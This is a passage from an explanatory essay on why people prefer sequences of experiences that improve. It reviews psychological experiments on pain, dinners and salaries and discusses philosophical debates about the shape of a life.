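A good fit doesn't show which of these causes is at work, because each would make β positive. Loewenstein and Prelec show that net improvement equals half the difference between anticipated and recollected utility, if anticipation counts each event once for every period before it and recollection counts it once for every period after it. A positive β could therefore reflect anticipation, but someone who never thinks about a dinner until the day arrives, and just dislikes it when things get worse, would have one too and would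 give the same ratings.

Adaptation can work in two ways, and the difference matters for whether the choice serves the person's interests. People may imagine living through a pay cut and correctly predict that it will hurt. Or they may dislike seeing the numbers fall on the page, much as they dislike a bet that could lose money, without predicting any feeling. Only the first kind of preference is a forecast of experienced utility, which could be right or wrong.

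Savoring can make people postpone a single dinner, whereas adaptation and recency need a series. Loewenstein and Prelec therefore expected more people to delay the French dinner when it was one of a pair, and their dinner study found that more did. The result suggests that something besides savoring affects people's choices about a series, but that could be adaptation, recency or just a reminder of the rule about saving the best for last.

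### Later tests with students, pigeons and monkeys

Later surveys have found the same basic pattern, though it is weaker for some kinds of events. Castillo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Save the Best for Last I*, asked college students similar questions online. As in the original study, fewer students saved the best for last when the events were further apart. Fewer also did so when the lists were longer, but part of that drop would occur even if people ordered activities at random, since the best one would come last a third of the time with three activities and an eighth of the time with eight. When 192 students ordered several kinds of outcomes, including schoolwork, exercise and leisure, a smaller share saved the best for last than in earlier studies. The share was highest for food and unpleasant stimuli.

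Real outcomes produced more varied choices. In a companion paper, *Save the best for last II*, Castillo, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that students ranked real and hypothetical outcomes almost the same way but were less consistent in the order they wanted to experience them. Castillo's (2020) dissertation on the same studies, *Save the Best for Last*, reports that only eight students took part in this comparison. Preschoolers in the companion paper mostly mixed activities they liked more with those they liked less.

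Older adults seem to prefer mixing too. Booker (2013) describes experiments at Cornell University in which younger adults wanted unpleasant experiences first and the best ones last, while older adults preferred to mix the good with the bad. In Loewenstein and Prelec's terms, older people may have a smaller β or a more negative σ.

In *Estimating Time Preferences for Leisure*, Luchini and Prati (2021) ran a lab experiment that offered participants real rewards of both money and leisure. Most wanted the money sooner and the leisure later, and their personal schedules could not fully explain the difference. This fits the idea that people can look forward to free time in a way they can't look forward to a payment.

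Andrade and Hackenberg (2012), in *Saving the Best for Last?*, seem to have found the opposite. Four pigeons chose between two series of four equal helpings of grain. In the "worsening" series, the gaps between helpings grew longer, with grain arriving 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds into the series, not counting time spent eating. In the "improving" series, the gaps grew shorter, with grain arriving at 30, 45, 55 and 60 seconds. The pigeons preferred the worsening series in all eight conditions that compared the two. Four people who chose between similar series of television clips did the same in five of six conditions. Yet when these people answered the question about the aunt, they favored seeing her first.

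The conflict is smaller than it looks. Every helping in the worsening series arrives either earlier than its counterpart in the improving series or at the same time, so choosing the improving series meant waiting longer for food that was no better. Someone who schedules two dinners, by contrast, can't have both of them sooner. Andrade and Hackenberg also admitted people to the main experiment only if they had first shown a clear preference for getting a single clip quickly, which excluded five of the eleven volunteers. The study is good evidence that a shrinking gap between rewards isn't attractive enough to make up for waiting longer, but weak evidence about whether people want the best part last. It also gives a reason for caution about surveys, since people chose between clips repeatedly and experienced the results, while the aunt was hypothetical.

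Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014), in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, varied the size of the rewards instead. Three rhesus monkeys received five squirts of juice half a second apart, then chose between repeating that series and taking a familiar series of five equal squirts. They valued a series that rose from 1 unit to 6 above a flat one with the same total, and the flat one above a series that fell from 6 to 1. They also valued squirts of 2, 2, 2 and 8 above the same four followed by a squirt of 1, even though the extra squirt added juice. Half a second leaves little time for savoring. Recency is a more likely cause, because the monkeys chose just after a series had finished, when its last squirts were freshest in memory.

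## The view that improvement is good in itself

Savoring, loss aversion and recency could each explain why people want things to get better, even if improvement had no value of its own. Several philosophers think improvement is good in itself, at least over a whole life.

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) gives the best-known example. One life begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends with disasters and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other. For example, the retirement in the first is as happy as the childhood in the second. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the life that improves to be better.

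The lives have the same total momentary well-being, which is how well off a person is at a particular time. For a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter to well-being, this is the same as experienced utility. Other philosophers also count things like health and success. Either view leaves open whether the value of a life is just the sum of its momentary well-being.

Velleman claims only that a reasonable person could think the rising life is better. That is enough for his argument, because the view that a life's value is the sum of the well-being in its moments rules out that judgment from the start. He adds that if lives were sums, a bad childhood would permanently lower the total a person could reach, yet nobody reads the early chapters of a biography and concludes that its subject is fifteen years "in the hole". A defender of the sum can accept that a bad childhood lowers the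 total, since someone who had a wonderful life after a wretched childhood might well have had a better one with a happy childhood too.

The preference may also be less common than Velleman supposes. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano (2025) point out that professional athletes and actors usually peak early, and ask whether students would turn down such a career for that reason. Most students probably wouldn't. But such a career may offer more good in total than the alternatives, so a student could accept it and still prefer a life that improves when the totals are equal.

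### The trend, the timing or the story

Someone who prefers the rising life may value the upward trend, give more weight to later years, or care that later success made earlier effort worthwhile. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015) quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin that helps to separate these reasons. One life has five twenty-year periods with well-being of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a second has the same numbers in reverse. Both total 250. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and simple addition would rank it above the rising one.

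If the trend matters, the climb from 10 to 90 adds value of its own. Suppose each unit of overall gain adds a tenth of a unit of value and each unit of overall loss subtracts a tenth. The rising life is then worth 258 and the falling life 242. Loewenstein and Prelec's formula gives extra value to improvement in a similar way, but it describes what people prefer, while the view that improvement is good in itself is about what is good for them.

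If later years matter more, the periods might get weights of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The rising life is then worth 320 and the falling life 280. This weighting is discounting in reverse, and it adds no value for the improvement itself.

If the story matters, one has to know what happened in each period and how the events were connected, as well as the five numbers.

In his 1982 essay "Goods and Lives", Michael Slote argued that the later years of a life deserve extra weight. He compared two politicians. One reaches high office after years of obscurity and dies in power. The other holds the same office in youth, loses it and never regains it. Slote thought most people would call the first man more fortunate, because they naturally give more weight to what happens late in life.

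In a review of Slote's book, Piper (1986) distinguishes this view from Slote's other claim, that the goals and successes of some stages of life matter more than those of others. In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Fletcher takes Slote to give the most weight to the prime of life, when a person is fully developed, and less to childhood and old age. On that reading, a life that peaks at 45 could be better than one that keeps improving until 85.

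In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also favored rising plans, for two reasons. He thought the pleasures of anticipation may be stronger than those of memory, so a rising plan may contain more enjoyment. This is a version of the argument from savoring. He also thought later activities can bring together the results of a whole life in a way that a declining plan does not allow, which is closer to valuing the story. Neither reason gives later years extra weight for being later, and Dorsey cites Rawls as holding that all parts of a life are equally important.

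### Why Velleman chose the story

Velleman agreed with Slote about the two politicians, but for a different reason. He imagined offering one of them ten years of political success in either his thirties or his fifties, without telling him anything else about his life, even his present age. Velleman expected the man to be roughly indifferent, but to care much more if he learned that the later success would complete a slow climb and the earlier one would come just before a collapse.

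That could mean that the trend matters. Velleman argued that the trend isn't enough by describing two ways for a politician's years of struggle to end. In one he wins an election, and in the other he wins the lottery and retires young. Velleman thinks the election adds more to the value of his life, even if he is equally well off at every moment in both lives and the trend is therefore the same. The election makes his struggles a good investment, while the lottery makes them unnecessary.

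In a second pair of lives, ten unhappy years of marriage precede lasting happiness. In one life, the couple work through their troubles. In the other, they divorce and the person quickly finds happiness with someone else. Velleman thinks the first life is better because the bad years led to the later happiness. To test whether it is better only because the person wanted the first marriage to succeed, he supposes that the person had also wanted, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but had never acted on the wish. Each ending then fulfills one desire and frustrates the other. Velleman still prefers the life in which the couple's effort saved the marriage.

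These examples depend on a later event changing the meaning of an earlier one. *Narrative and Personal Good* (National Humanities Center, 2010) defines this change in meaning as a change in which judgments of the earlier event are true and which emotions about it are appropriate. Regret might be appropriate for ten years spent on a failed marriage, but not for ten hard years that made the marriage work.

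Velleman concludes that no formula can calculate the value of a life from the amounts and order of momentary well-being. A formula with weights would also let enough early happiness make up for any later disaster. With the weights used above, raising well-being in the first period of the falling life from 90 to 130 would make that life as good as the rising one. Velleman thinks there may be some bad turns in a life's story that nothing can make up for.

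But he does not think the story always takes priority. People live from moment to moment as well as over a lifetime, and he holds that they have a real interest in both. He therefore gives no rule for weighing a better life story against a miserable year.

In *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, Dunkle (2021) argues that a pauper who becomes king seems better off than a king who becomes a pauper because the pauper's life shows growth. He denies that redeeming earlier hardship is valuable.

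Dorsey defends the importance of a life's story but thinks the life's value could still be the sum of the values of its moments. Winning the Heisman Trophy, college football's top award, would normally be a very good moment. He suggests that it was less good for O. J. Simpson, even at the time, because it became part of a public downfall. If later events can change the value of earlier moments, we can add up the changed values. Velleman rejects this, arguing that nobody thinks a deprived childhood was less bad at the time because the child's hopes eventually came true. The two approaches can rank lives identically, but on Dorsey's, even a perfect record of how each moment felt would leave out part of its value.

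### Whether a rise is worth having for its own sake

Joshua Glasgow argues that gains are good in themselves, even if they have no part in a larger story, and that declines are bad in themselves. In a passage that Dorsey quotes, Glasgow gives the example of a woman who loses someone she loves. Besides the loss and the sadness, it is bad for her that she is now worse off than she used to be.

Dorsey thinks an upward trend is usually only a sign of something else that is good, such as a successful long-term project. He compares Jack McKeon, a baseball manager who won the World Series in his seventies, with John Riggins, a football star whose career peaked at 33. Each had a career suited to his sport, and Dorsey sees no reason to favor McKeon's life just because its high point came later.

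Hersch and Weltman (2024) object in *It's Not the Slope that Matters* that Glasgow counts what people lose but not what they never had. In Temkin's example, the falling life loses 80 units between the first period and the last, but the rising life starts 80 units lower than the falling one. Someone who fails to get her dream job may have as much to regret as someone who loses it, even if her well-being never falls.

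Another problem is that if a rising life is better, people would seem to have a reason to make its beginning worse. Fletcher imagines parents who expect their child to have a fairly good adult life and move to a duller town to make the childhood slightly worse. He thinks they don't have even a weak reason to do this.

Glasgow answers that the value of a trend may always be smaller than the difference between its first and last moments. Suppose a life would stay at 50 for all five periods. Lowering the first period to 40 removes 10 units and creates a rise of 10, but under this limit the rise is worth less than 10 units, so the change makes the life worse. Fletcher finds the limit ad hoc. Even with the limit, the trend could still outweigh the two extra units in the falling life in Temkin's example, because the first and last periods of his two lives differ by 80.

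Fletcher proposes that only the end of a life counts extra, perhaps as little as its last few hours. This favors Velleman's rising life, which ends well, without giving anyone a reason to spoil a childhood. If two strangers were in equal pain, one of them was about to die, and there was only one dose of painkiller, Fletcher would give it to the dying person. He also accepts that it may sometimes be better for a life to end at a high point than to continue at a lower but still good level.

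### A decline that nobody notices

Henry Sidgwick, the utilitarian philosopher, held in *The Methods of Ethics* that rational people have an equal concern for all parts of their conscious lives. This rules out ordinary impatience and also giving extra weight to later years, as Slote does. But as Dorsey points out, a rational person could still care about the story of their life, since they can care how events are connected without caring about their dates.

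Fred Feldman, a hedonist, has an objection that also applies to the story. As Hersch and Weltman present it, people either notice the direction of their lives or they don't. If they notice, the rising life brings extra pleasure, or the falling one extra distress, so the totals are no longer equal. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the direction made any difference to them. A person might also notice a decline and be distressed by it, but have other pleasures that exactly offset the distress. Feldman can reply that the total already includes that distress.

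Hersch and Weltman add that readers may judge the two lives by imagining themselves partway through. Suppose a falling life has five stages worth 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2 units of well-being, and a rising life has the same stages in reverse. After two stages of the falling life, 17 units remain. Anyone at that point would rather have the last three stages of the rising life, which are worth 45. But this is just a preference for more well-being, since switching would bring the total to 80 instead of 52, so it does not show that either complete life is better.

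Both explanations are reasons to test the claim on someone who never notices the trend. Dorsey imagines that Simpson doesn't mind having once been better off and cares only about how wretched prison is now. Dorsey still thinks the downfall makes Simpson's life worse. But the example includes a ruined reputation and a criminal conviction, so it is hard to tell whether readers are reacting to the order of events or to the disgrace.

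In another, cleaner example of Dorsey's, two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that give them simple pleasure and nothing else. Twice a year, one machine raises the pleasure slightly and the other lowers it, and the lifetime totals are the same. Neither person ever notices a change. Dorsey thinks the order could not matter, and this is a strong reason to doubt that a trend has value by itself. Fletcher replies that lives without any pain are too strange to judge, and that ending a life in pain seems worse than starting it that way. But people who find the painful ending worse may be reacting to the thought of someone with nothing better ahead.

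The lives in the machines are not evidence against Velleman's view, because they contain no efforts that could succeed or fail. One case that would test his view is an architect whose rejected designs become a celebrated building after she dies. He allows that events after death may affect the value of a life, so he could say that hers went better than she knew. Richard Kraut's *Well-Being and Time* (2018) defends the opposite view, that a life's story matters to well-being only when it affects experience. Velleman and Kraut disagree about whether anything a person never feels can be good for them, and better examples of rising and falling lives are unlikely to settle that question.

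Bruckner (2019), in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, takes a position between them. He argues that the shape of a life can be good or bad for a person, depending on what they desire. Dorsey objects that someone who goes from prison to a great coaching career has gained something important even if she never wanted her life to have an upward shape. But she wanted to leave prison and succeed as a coach, and fulfilling those desires may be all she gained.

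### From whole lives to dinners

Dorsey also asks whether order matters over a weekend. On one weekend, he enjoys a football party on Friday and then has a hangover through Sunday. On the other, he starts with the hangover and ends with the party. He thinks neither weekend is better, but Glasgow accepts that the improving one is better. Fletcher replies that endings can matter for whole lives without mattering for their parts, just as the end of a novel matters more than the end of each chapter.

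Most of the choices in Loewenstein and Prelec's studies were on this smaller scale. Having a Greek dinner before a French one does not redeem the Greek dinner, and seeing an irritating aunt first does not affect anyone's long-term projects. The story version therefore gives those choices little support. It gives more support to preferring a rising salary, because the rise can show that years of training were worthwhile, but not if the employer has only rearranged the same payments.

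Only a view like Glasgow's implies that a minute of easing pain is better than a minute of worsening pain when the total is the same and neither affects what comes later. Velleman allows that a life spent entirely in inactive semiconsciousness, with almost no story, would be worth just the sum of its moments. A minute of pain usually has no more of a story than such a life. The last minute of a marathon is one exception, because the runner may have good reason to care how it ends.

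## The view that these choices are mistakes about experience

On the error view, people want their experiences to be as good as possible, but they compare series of experiences in a way that doesn't match what living through them is like. The best evidence that a preference for improvement can be a mistake comes from laboratory experiments in which people undergo pain that eases and judge it afterwards.

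People may misjudge past episodes because they remember only a few moments of each, and then repeat the episode they remember more fondly. They may expect a good event to feel better after a bad one when it won't. They may also extend a trend past the last outcome. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, give the example of the series 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2. Both total 9, but someone who imagines each continuing for one more period compares 2, 3, 4, 5 with 4, 3, 2, 1, which total 14 and 10.

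Calling a choice a mistake requires a standard other than the choice itself. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) defend judging an episode by the sum of its moments, using the example of a painful daily injection. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth is adding up suffering. The main experiments rely only on a weaker rule, temporal monotonicity, which holds that adding a painful moment to the end of an episode can only make it worse. Someone who thinks a trend or an ending has value of its own could reject even this rule, so the case for calling a choice a mistake is strongest when the person choosing also gets a fact wrong.

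### Pain judged by its worst and last moments

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a study by Varey and Kahneman (1992) of how people judge someone else's discomfort. Participants saw sets of ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes by a person exposed to something unpleasant, such as loud drilling. One set was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. The second set contains everything in the first plus five more minutes of discomfort, but participants judged it much less unpleasant.

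Their judgments were close to an average of the worst rating and the last one. That average is 8 for the shorter series, where both ratings are 8, and 6 for the longer series, where they are 8 and 4. Adding up all the ratings gives the opposite ranking, with 15 for the shorter series and 19 for the longer one. Across all the series, the worst and last ratings together explained 94 percent of the variation in people's judgments, and length explained only another 3 percent.

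Participants were reading numbers, not recalling feelings, so fading memories of pain can't explain the result, but extrapolation might. A series that stops at 8 doesn't show how the person felt five minutes later, and a participant who assumed the discomfort continued would have had good reason to judge the series worse.

Kahneman and his coauthors avoided this problem by having people experience both versions. In each of two trials, 32 male students held a hand in cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C, which is moderately painful. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, using the other hand, and continued for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps gradually warmed the water to about 15°C. Some students had the short trial first and others the long one. During each trial they turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial,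 and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 participants chose the long trial, although the short one would have minimized their pain. Average discomfort at 60 seconds was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. Over the long trial's extra half-minute, it fell by an average of 2.65 points to about 5.7, which is still unpleasant. If the pain was worst at 60 seconds, the average of the worst and last moments is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one.

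The students who felt the pain ease were the most likely to choose the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose it. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose the long trial and 6 chose the short one. Kahneman and colleagues also ran the experiment without the dial, in case rating the pain had drawn attention to its last moments, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

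The students misjudged their discomfort, even if their choice might be defended on the ground that improvement is good in itself. They rated the long trial as having caused less discomfort overall, though it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. One student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. On average, the students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their decisions. Their choices had a correlation of 0.80 with their memory of overall discomfort and only 0.16 with their memory of duration.

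The students therefore misjudged which of two past episodes had hurt more, and used that judgment to choose the next one. People who plan ahead from a description, as when scheduling a visit with an irritating aunt, may not make the same error. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would rather keep his hand in slowly warming water. They also think few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to remember a procedure more fondly. If they are right, people lose the preference once someone points out the extra pain.

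The experiment did not test dread either. The students didn't know in advance that the two trials would differ, so they had no reason to dread one more than the other, and they expected the third trial to follow shortly. A person who asks for the first available dental appointment is trying to shorten the wait. She is not choosing a longer or more painful filling, and the cold-water results don't show that she is wrong about how the wait would feel.

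### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to either a standard colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, or one with a gentler ending. For the gentler ending, before removing the tube, the doctor left its tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes, which hurts less than the rest of the examination. The doctor opened an envelope with the assignment only at the final stage, and the patients never learned which version they had. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and judged the whole procedure once the drugs had worn off.

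| | Usual ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort as remembered, from 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the gentler ending remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, and the size of the difference fits the pattern in the earlier studies. The average of the worst and last pain is 5.3 for the usual ending and 4.85 for the gentler one. This difference of 0.45 is close to the 0.5 difference in remembered discomfort.

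But the last few minutes did not dominate the patients' memories. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes and 0.32 with pain in the first three, so the ending predicted a patient's memory hardly better than the beginning did. The correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.10. These patients had some idea of how intense the pain had been on average, but took little account of how long it had lasted.

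The trial also gives weaker evidence of a mistake than the cold-water experiment. For any one patient, leaving the tube at rest could only add discomfort. But the group with the gentler ending had slightly lower average pain, probably by chance. Multiplying average pain by the procedure's length gives a total of about 97 for that group and 99 for the other. If the totals were that close, the patients with milder memories were not clearly wrong about which procedure hurt less.

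It is also uncertain whether a better memory makes people more likely to return. The difference between the return rates, 53 and 48 percent, is not statistically significant. However, more of the patients with the usual ending had already had a colonoscopy (47 percent against 41), and such patients return more often anyway. After adjusting for this and two other differences, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the gentler ending raised the odds of returning by 41 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 96 percent. Patients who had the gentler ending may have dreaded the next examination less, but the study did not measure how they felt beforehand.

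In *More pain or less?* (1996), Broome asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if this makes it end more gently. Doing so would cause more pain, but the patient would judge the episode less bad. Kahneman and colleagues note that patients would probably refuse the extra pain if a doctor described it, but most of those who had tried both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. People usually trust a choice based on experience more than one based on a description, but the experienced patient is relying on a faulty memory. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should prevail. A doctor who thinks the gentler ending brings more people back for cancer screening has another reason to offer it, even if patients' memories are inaccurate.

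Kahneman and colleagues did not claim that endings always matter this much. They thought length would probably count when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect, and they suspected that the first moments sometimes dominate the memory. *On the making of an experience* reports two experiments in which the link between an experience's pattern and its overall rating depended on whether people saw the experience as continuous or as several parts. Two restaurant dinners a month apart are clearly separate, so people may not judge them as they judge 90 seconds of cold water.

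### Contrast that people expect but do not feel

A person might also put the worse of two events first because she expects it to make the better one more enjoyable. In a passage that Loewenstein and Prelec quote, Adam Smith described a man who lives within his income and slowly becomes more comfortable. The man enjoys his new ease "with double satisfaction" because he has felt the hardship of doing without it. This is a contrast effect, in which comparing an outcome with an earlier or later one changes how it feels. According to Frederick and Loewenstein, several studies have found that thoughts about contrast help explain why people prefer improving series.

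In *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs about Hedonic Contrast*, Novemsky and Ratner (2003) found that participants expected to enjoy a jellybean more if they ate it after a worse one. When they actually ate the jellybeans, the order made no such difference.

Novemsky and Ratner also found a reason why people may not learn this from their own experience. After a short delay, participants remembered correctly that there had been no contrast effect, but after a long delay they recalled one that they had never felt. A person who has saved the best for last many times could therefore remember a series of successes and keep doing it. The false memories disappeared when participants focused on their enjoyment.

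The experiments show only that people misjudge how a worse experience affects their enjoyment of the next one. This error is often harmless, because someone gets the same enjoyment from two jellybeans in either order. It is harmful if she gives up money or time to get the order she wants. For example, a student who puts off a French dinner by a month so that it will taste better after a Greek one gains nothing by waiting if the Greek dinner doesn't improve it.

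But she may have had other reasons to wait. If she spends the month looking forward to the French dinner, she has gained something even if it tastes the same when it comes. Likewise, eating the nasty jellybean first to avoid dreading it can make sense even if the next one tastes no better. Jellybeans are also a poor test of slower changes. People get used to a standard of living over years, and a cut in it might hurt even if one flavor has no effect on the next.

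### Choosing the salary that buys less

The choice between rising and falling pay looks like a simpler mistake, because one can work out how much money it costs. According to Frederick and Loewenstein, 83 percent of respondents in the 1991 survey preferred the salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 to the one that fell. The survey comes from Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*

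Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year, and ignore taxes and inflation. A worker who saved the early surplus from the falling salary could then spend $195 more in every year than the rising salary pays:

| Year | Rising pay | Falling pay | Spending from falling pay | Savings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23,000 | $27,000 | $23,195 | $3,805 |
| 2 | $24,000 | $26,000 | $24,195 | $5,800 |
| 3 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,195 | $5,895 |
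| 4 | $26,000 | $24,000 | $26,195 | $3,995 |
| 5 | $27,000 | $23,000 | $27,195 | $0 |

The worker's standard of living rises every year even though the salary falls, so someone who wants a life that keeps getting better can have it on the falling salary, with a little extra each year. Adam Smith's contented man does much the same, since his growing comfort comes from saving.

Loewenstein and Sicherman considered three explanations for the preference for rising pay. Wages may be special in some way, such as their association with productivity. People may care about changes in what they consume as well as the amount. Or they may be irrational. If so, explaining the advantage of falling pay should have changed their minds, but it had little effect.

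This result counts against the idea that people had simply overlooked the interest, but it doesn't rule out a more stubborn mistake. People who picture a salary falling from $27,000 to $23,000 may imagine a household cutting back year after year, even after hearing that it needn't. If so, they were wrong about the life they were turning down. But the survey recorded only which salary people preferred, so it can't show whether watching a paycheck shrink is unpleasant even for a worker with money in the bank. If it is, giving up $195 a year to avoid it might be reasonable, and more reasonable still if people also dread each cut.

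### Whether a rising salary protects people from themselves

The table assumes that the worker will save $3,805 in the first year and leave it alone. But someone who expects to spend every paycheck would live on $27,000 at first and $23,000 at the end with the falling salary. The rising salary would leave them more to spend in later years, as saving would.

Some evidence suggests that people use rising pay to make themselves save. Neumark (1995), in *Are Rising Earnings Profiles a Forced-Saving Mechanism?*, looked at Americans who have too much tax withheld from their pay and get a refund later, as people might if they wanted help with saving. Their earnings started lower and rose more steeply than other people's, as the forced-saving explanation predicts. But people with steeply rising earnings may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with self-control.

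Field experiments give more direct evidence. *Pay Me Later* (2021) studied a scheme that let workers defer part of their wages for three months at zero interest. The scheme was popular and raised savings. Two years later, after two more rounds, the workers who had been offered it had made lasting improvements to their homes. A follow-up experiment found that workers wanted the scheme partly because it helped with self-control. The scheme's popularity also suggested that they lacked other good ways to save.

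In another experiment, 72 percent of workers preferred deferred payments. Workers randomly assigned to lump-sum payments cut the share of income they spent immediately by 25 percent. The workers blamed temptation for their trouble with saving, but *Income Timing, Savings Constraints, and Temptation Spending* reports little evidence for this and attributes the trouble to other causes. If that is right, some workers can't easily follow the advice to take the money early and save it. This defends their choice of later pay, but it is a weaker defense of the same choice by an American museum visitor with a bank account.

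A choice can also be sensible when another option pays at least as much in every case. In *Self-Control at Work*, a year-long experiment with data entry workers, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2013) offered contracts that paid less than the standard one if output was low and no more if it was high. A worker who looked only at the pay for each level of output would never pick such a contract. Workers picked one 36 percent of the time, to motivate themselves to work harder later. The contracts raised output as much as an 18 percent increase in pay per piece would have. The workers had correctly predicted that they would slack off without a penalty.

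This weakens the argument from the table. The table shows that one salary could pay for more spending every year, but not that a particular worker would spend more every year if she took it. Whether she is making a mistake depends on what she would do with the early money. Loewenstein and Sicherman's respondents may have judged their own discipline correctly or underestimated it.

Another reply is that rising pay is a sign of progress. Employers who cut someone's salary every year usually have a reason, and a new employer might offer less to someone who earned $23,000 last year than to someone who earned $27,000. Respondents could also expect each salary to keep moving in the same direction after the fifth year. Frederick and Loewenstein note that people may make this assumption even when an experimenter assures them that a falling salary has no bearing on their future pay. A respondent who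 doesn't believe the assurance is making a sensible choice about a different job from the one in the question, so the choice reveals little about whether they would want improvement for its own sake.

These replies are about money and work, so they don't explain why a patient would move a filling from next month to tomorrow. If he is making a mistake, he is probably overestimating how much the wait would bother him.

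## The view that the question creates the preference

Frederick and Loewenstein argue that what people seem to want depends on how they are asked. By 2008, nearly every study of preferences over series of events, including several by Loewenstein, had used the same method. People looked at several series, some rising and some falling, and rated them or picked one. This may lead people to think about little besides the trend, and people who notice only the trend will probably favor a rising series. When Frederick and Loewenstein asked about similar events in other ways, the preference for improvement mostly disappeared.

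### Nine reasons to care about order

They list nine motives that could affect how someone judges a series.

Three factors favor a rising series: savoring and dread, contrast with earlier items, and extrapolation, in which people imagine the series continuing past its last item.

The motives for preferring a falling series are the usual reasons for discounting: later outcomes may never arrive, people can invest money they receive early, and some people are impatient.

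A flat series appeals to people for other reasons. The tenth massage of the year adds less than the first. Someone may want to be fair to their future self as well as their present one. Or they may divide things equally because that is an easy rule, without asking whether it is best.

A person can have all nine motives, and the task affects which of them come to mind. Choosing between two orders draws attention to contrast and extrapolation. Naming a price makes people think about interest and what else they could do with the money. Sharing out a fixed number of treats suggests an equal split.

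The theory includes so many conflicting motives that some combination of them will fit almost any answer. It can be shown to be wrong only if it also predicts which task will bring out which motive, and Frederick and Loewenstein tested those predictions.

### Thirty headaches in eight years

In the first test, 100 people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh imagined that they would see only 30 movies over the next eight years, and wrote down how many they would watch each year. They did the same for 30 free massages and 30 severe headaches. Then 90 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spread 20 headaches, 20 massages and 20 sushi dinners over five years. The table shows the share of people who created each kind of series. A rising series of headaches is one in which most come early, so life gets better.

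| Events | Falling | Flat | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (jury pool) | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| Massages (jury pool) | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Headaches (jury pool) | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Headaches (MIT) | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Massages (MIT) | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| Sushi dinners (MIT) | 37% | 55% | 8% |

Counting pleasures and pains together, about half of the series were flat, and the rest were as likely to fall as to rise. But people who didn't spread massages or sushi evenly mostly wanted more of them early, and many people wanted the headaches early too. The MIT students put an average of 7.8 headaches in the first year and 2.4 in the last. Frederick and Loewenstein take this as a sign that dread is stronger than savoring.

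How early a person scheduled massages was almost unrelated to how early the same person scheduled headaches, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.05. If each person applied one discount rate to everything, those who wanted their massages soonest would have put off their headaches the longest. Experience with the event mattered more. MIT students who had had a professional massage put six of the 20 massages in the first year, compared with about four for students who had never had one.

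The flat answers don't contradict the earlier finding that people choose rising series over falling ones. Under Loewenstein and Prelec's formula, a person might have the same weights as before, 0.1 for improvement and −0.2 for uneven spreading, and four units of pleasure to divide between two years. An even split is then worth 4, one unit followed by three is worth 3.9, and three followed by one is worth 3.7. This person will split the pleasure evenly if allowed to, and will pick the rising series if the only alternative is the falling one. Neither choice depends on how the question is worded. The formula explains the sushi dinners less well, since the students who put more of them early outnumbered those who saved them for later by more than four to one.

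### The same events, chosen and priced

A more direct test keeps the events the same and changes only the question. Frederick and Loewenstein repeated the study of French and Greek dinners with 340 students and airport travelers. Half said which order they preferred, and 51 percent of them wanted the French dinner second. The other half said which order they would pay more for, and only 37 percent of them chose the one with the French dinner second.

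They also described a three-day psychology experiment to students at Princeton. One day involved an electric shock and a blood sample, another involved holding a hand in ice water for 90 seconds, and the third involved counting how often the word "the" appeared in some paragraphs. Of the students who chose between two orders, 73 percent wanted the shock first and the counting last. Other students saw only one order and named the smallest payment they would accept for taking part. They asked for about the same amount whichever order they saw.

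Equal prices are compatible with a mild preference. A student who would slightly rather get the shock over with might choose to have it on Monday and still ask for $30 either way. But if most people had that preference, those who gave different prices should have asked for more when the shock came last. In a follow-up study, 150 students at Carnegie Mellon University priced both orders. Nineteen percent asked for more when the shock came last, 16 percent when it came first, and 65 percent asked for the same amount for both orders.

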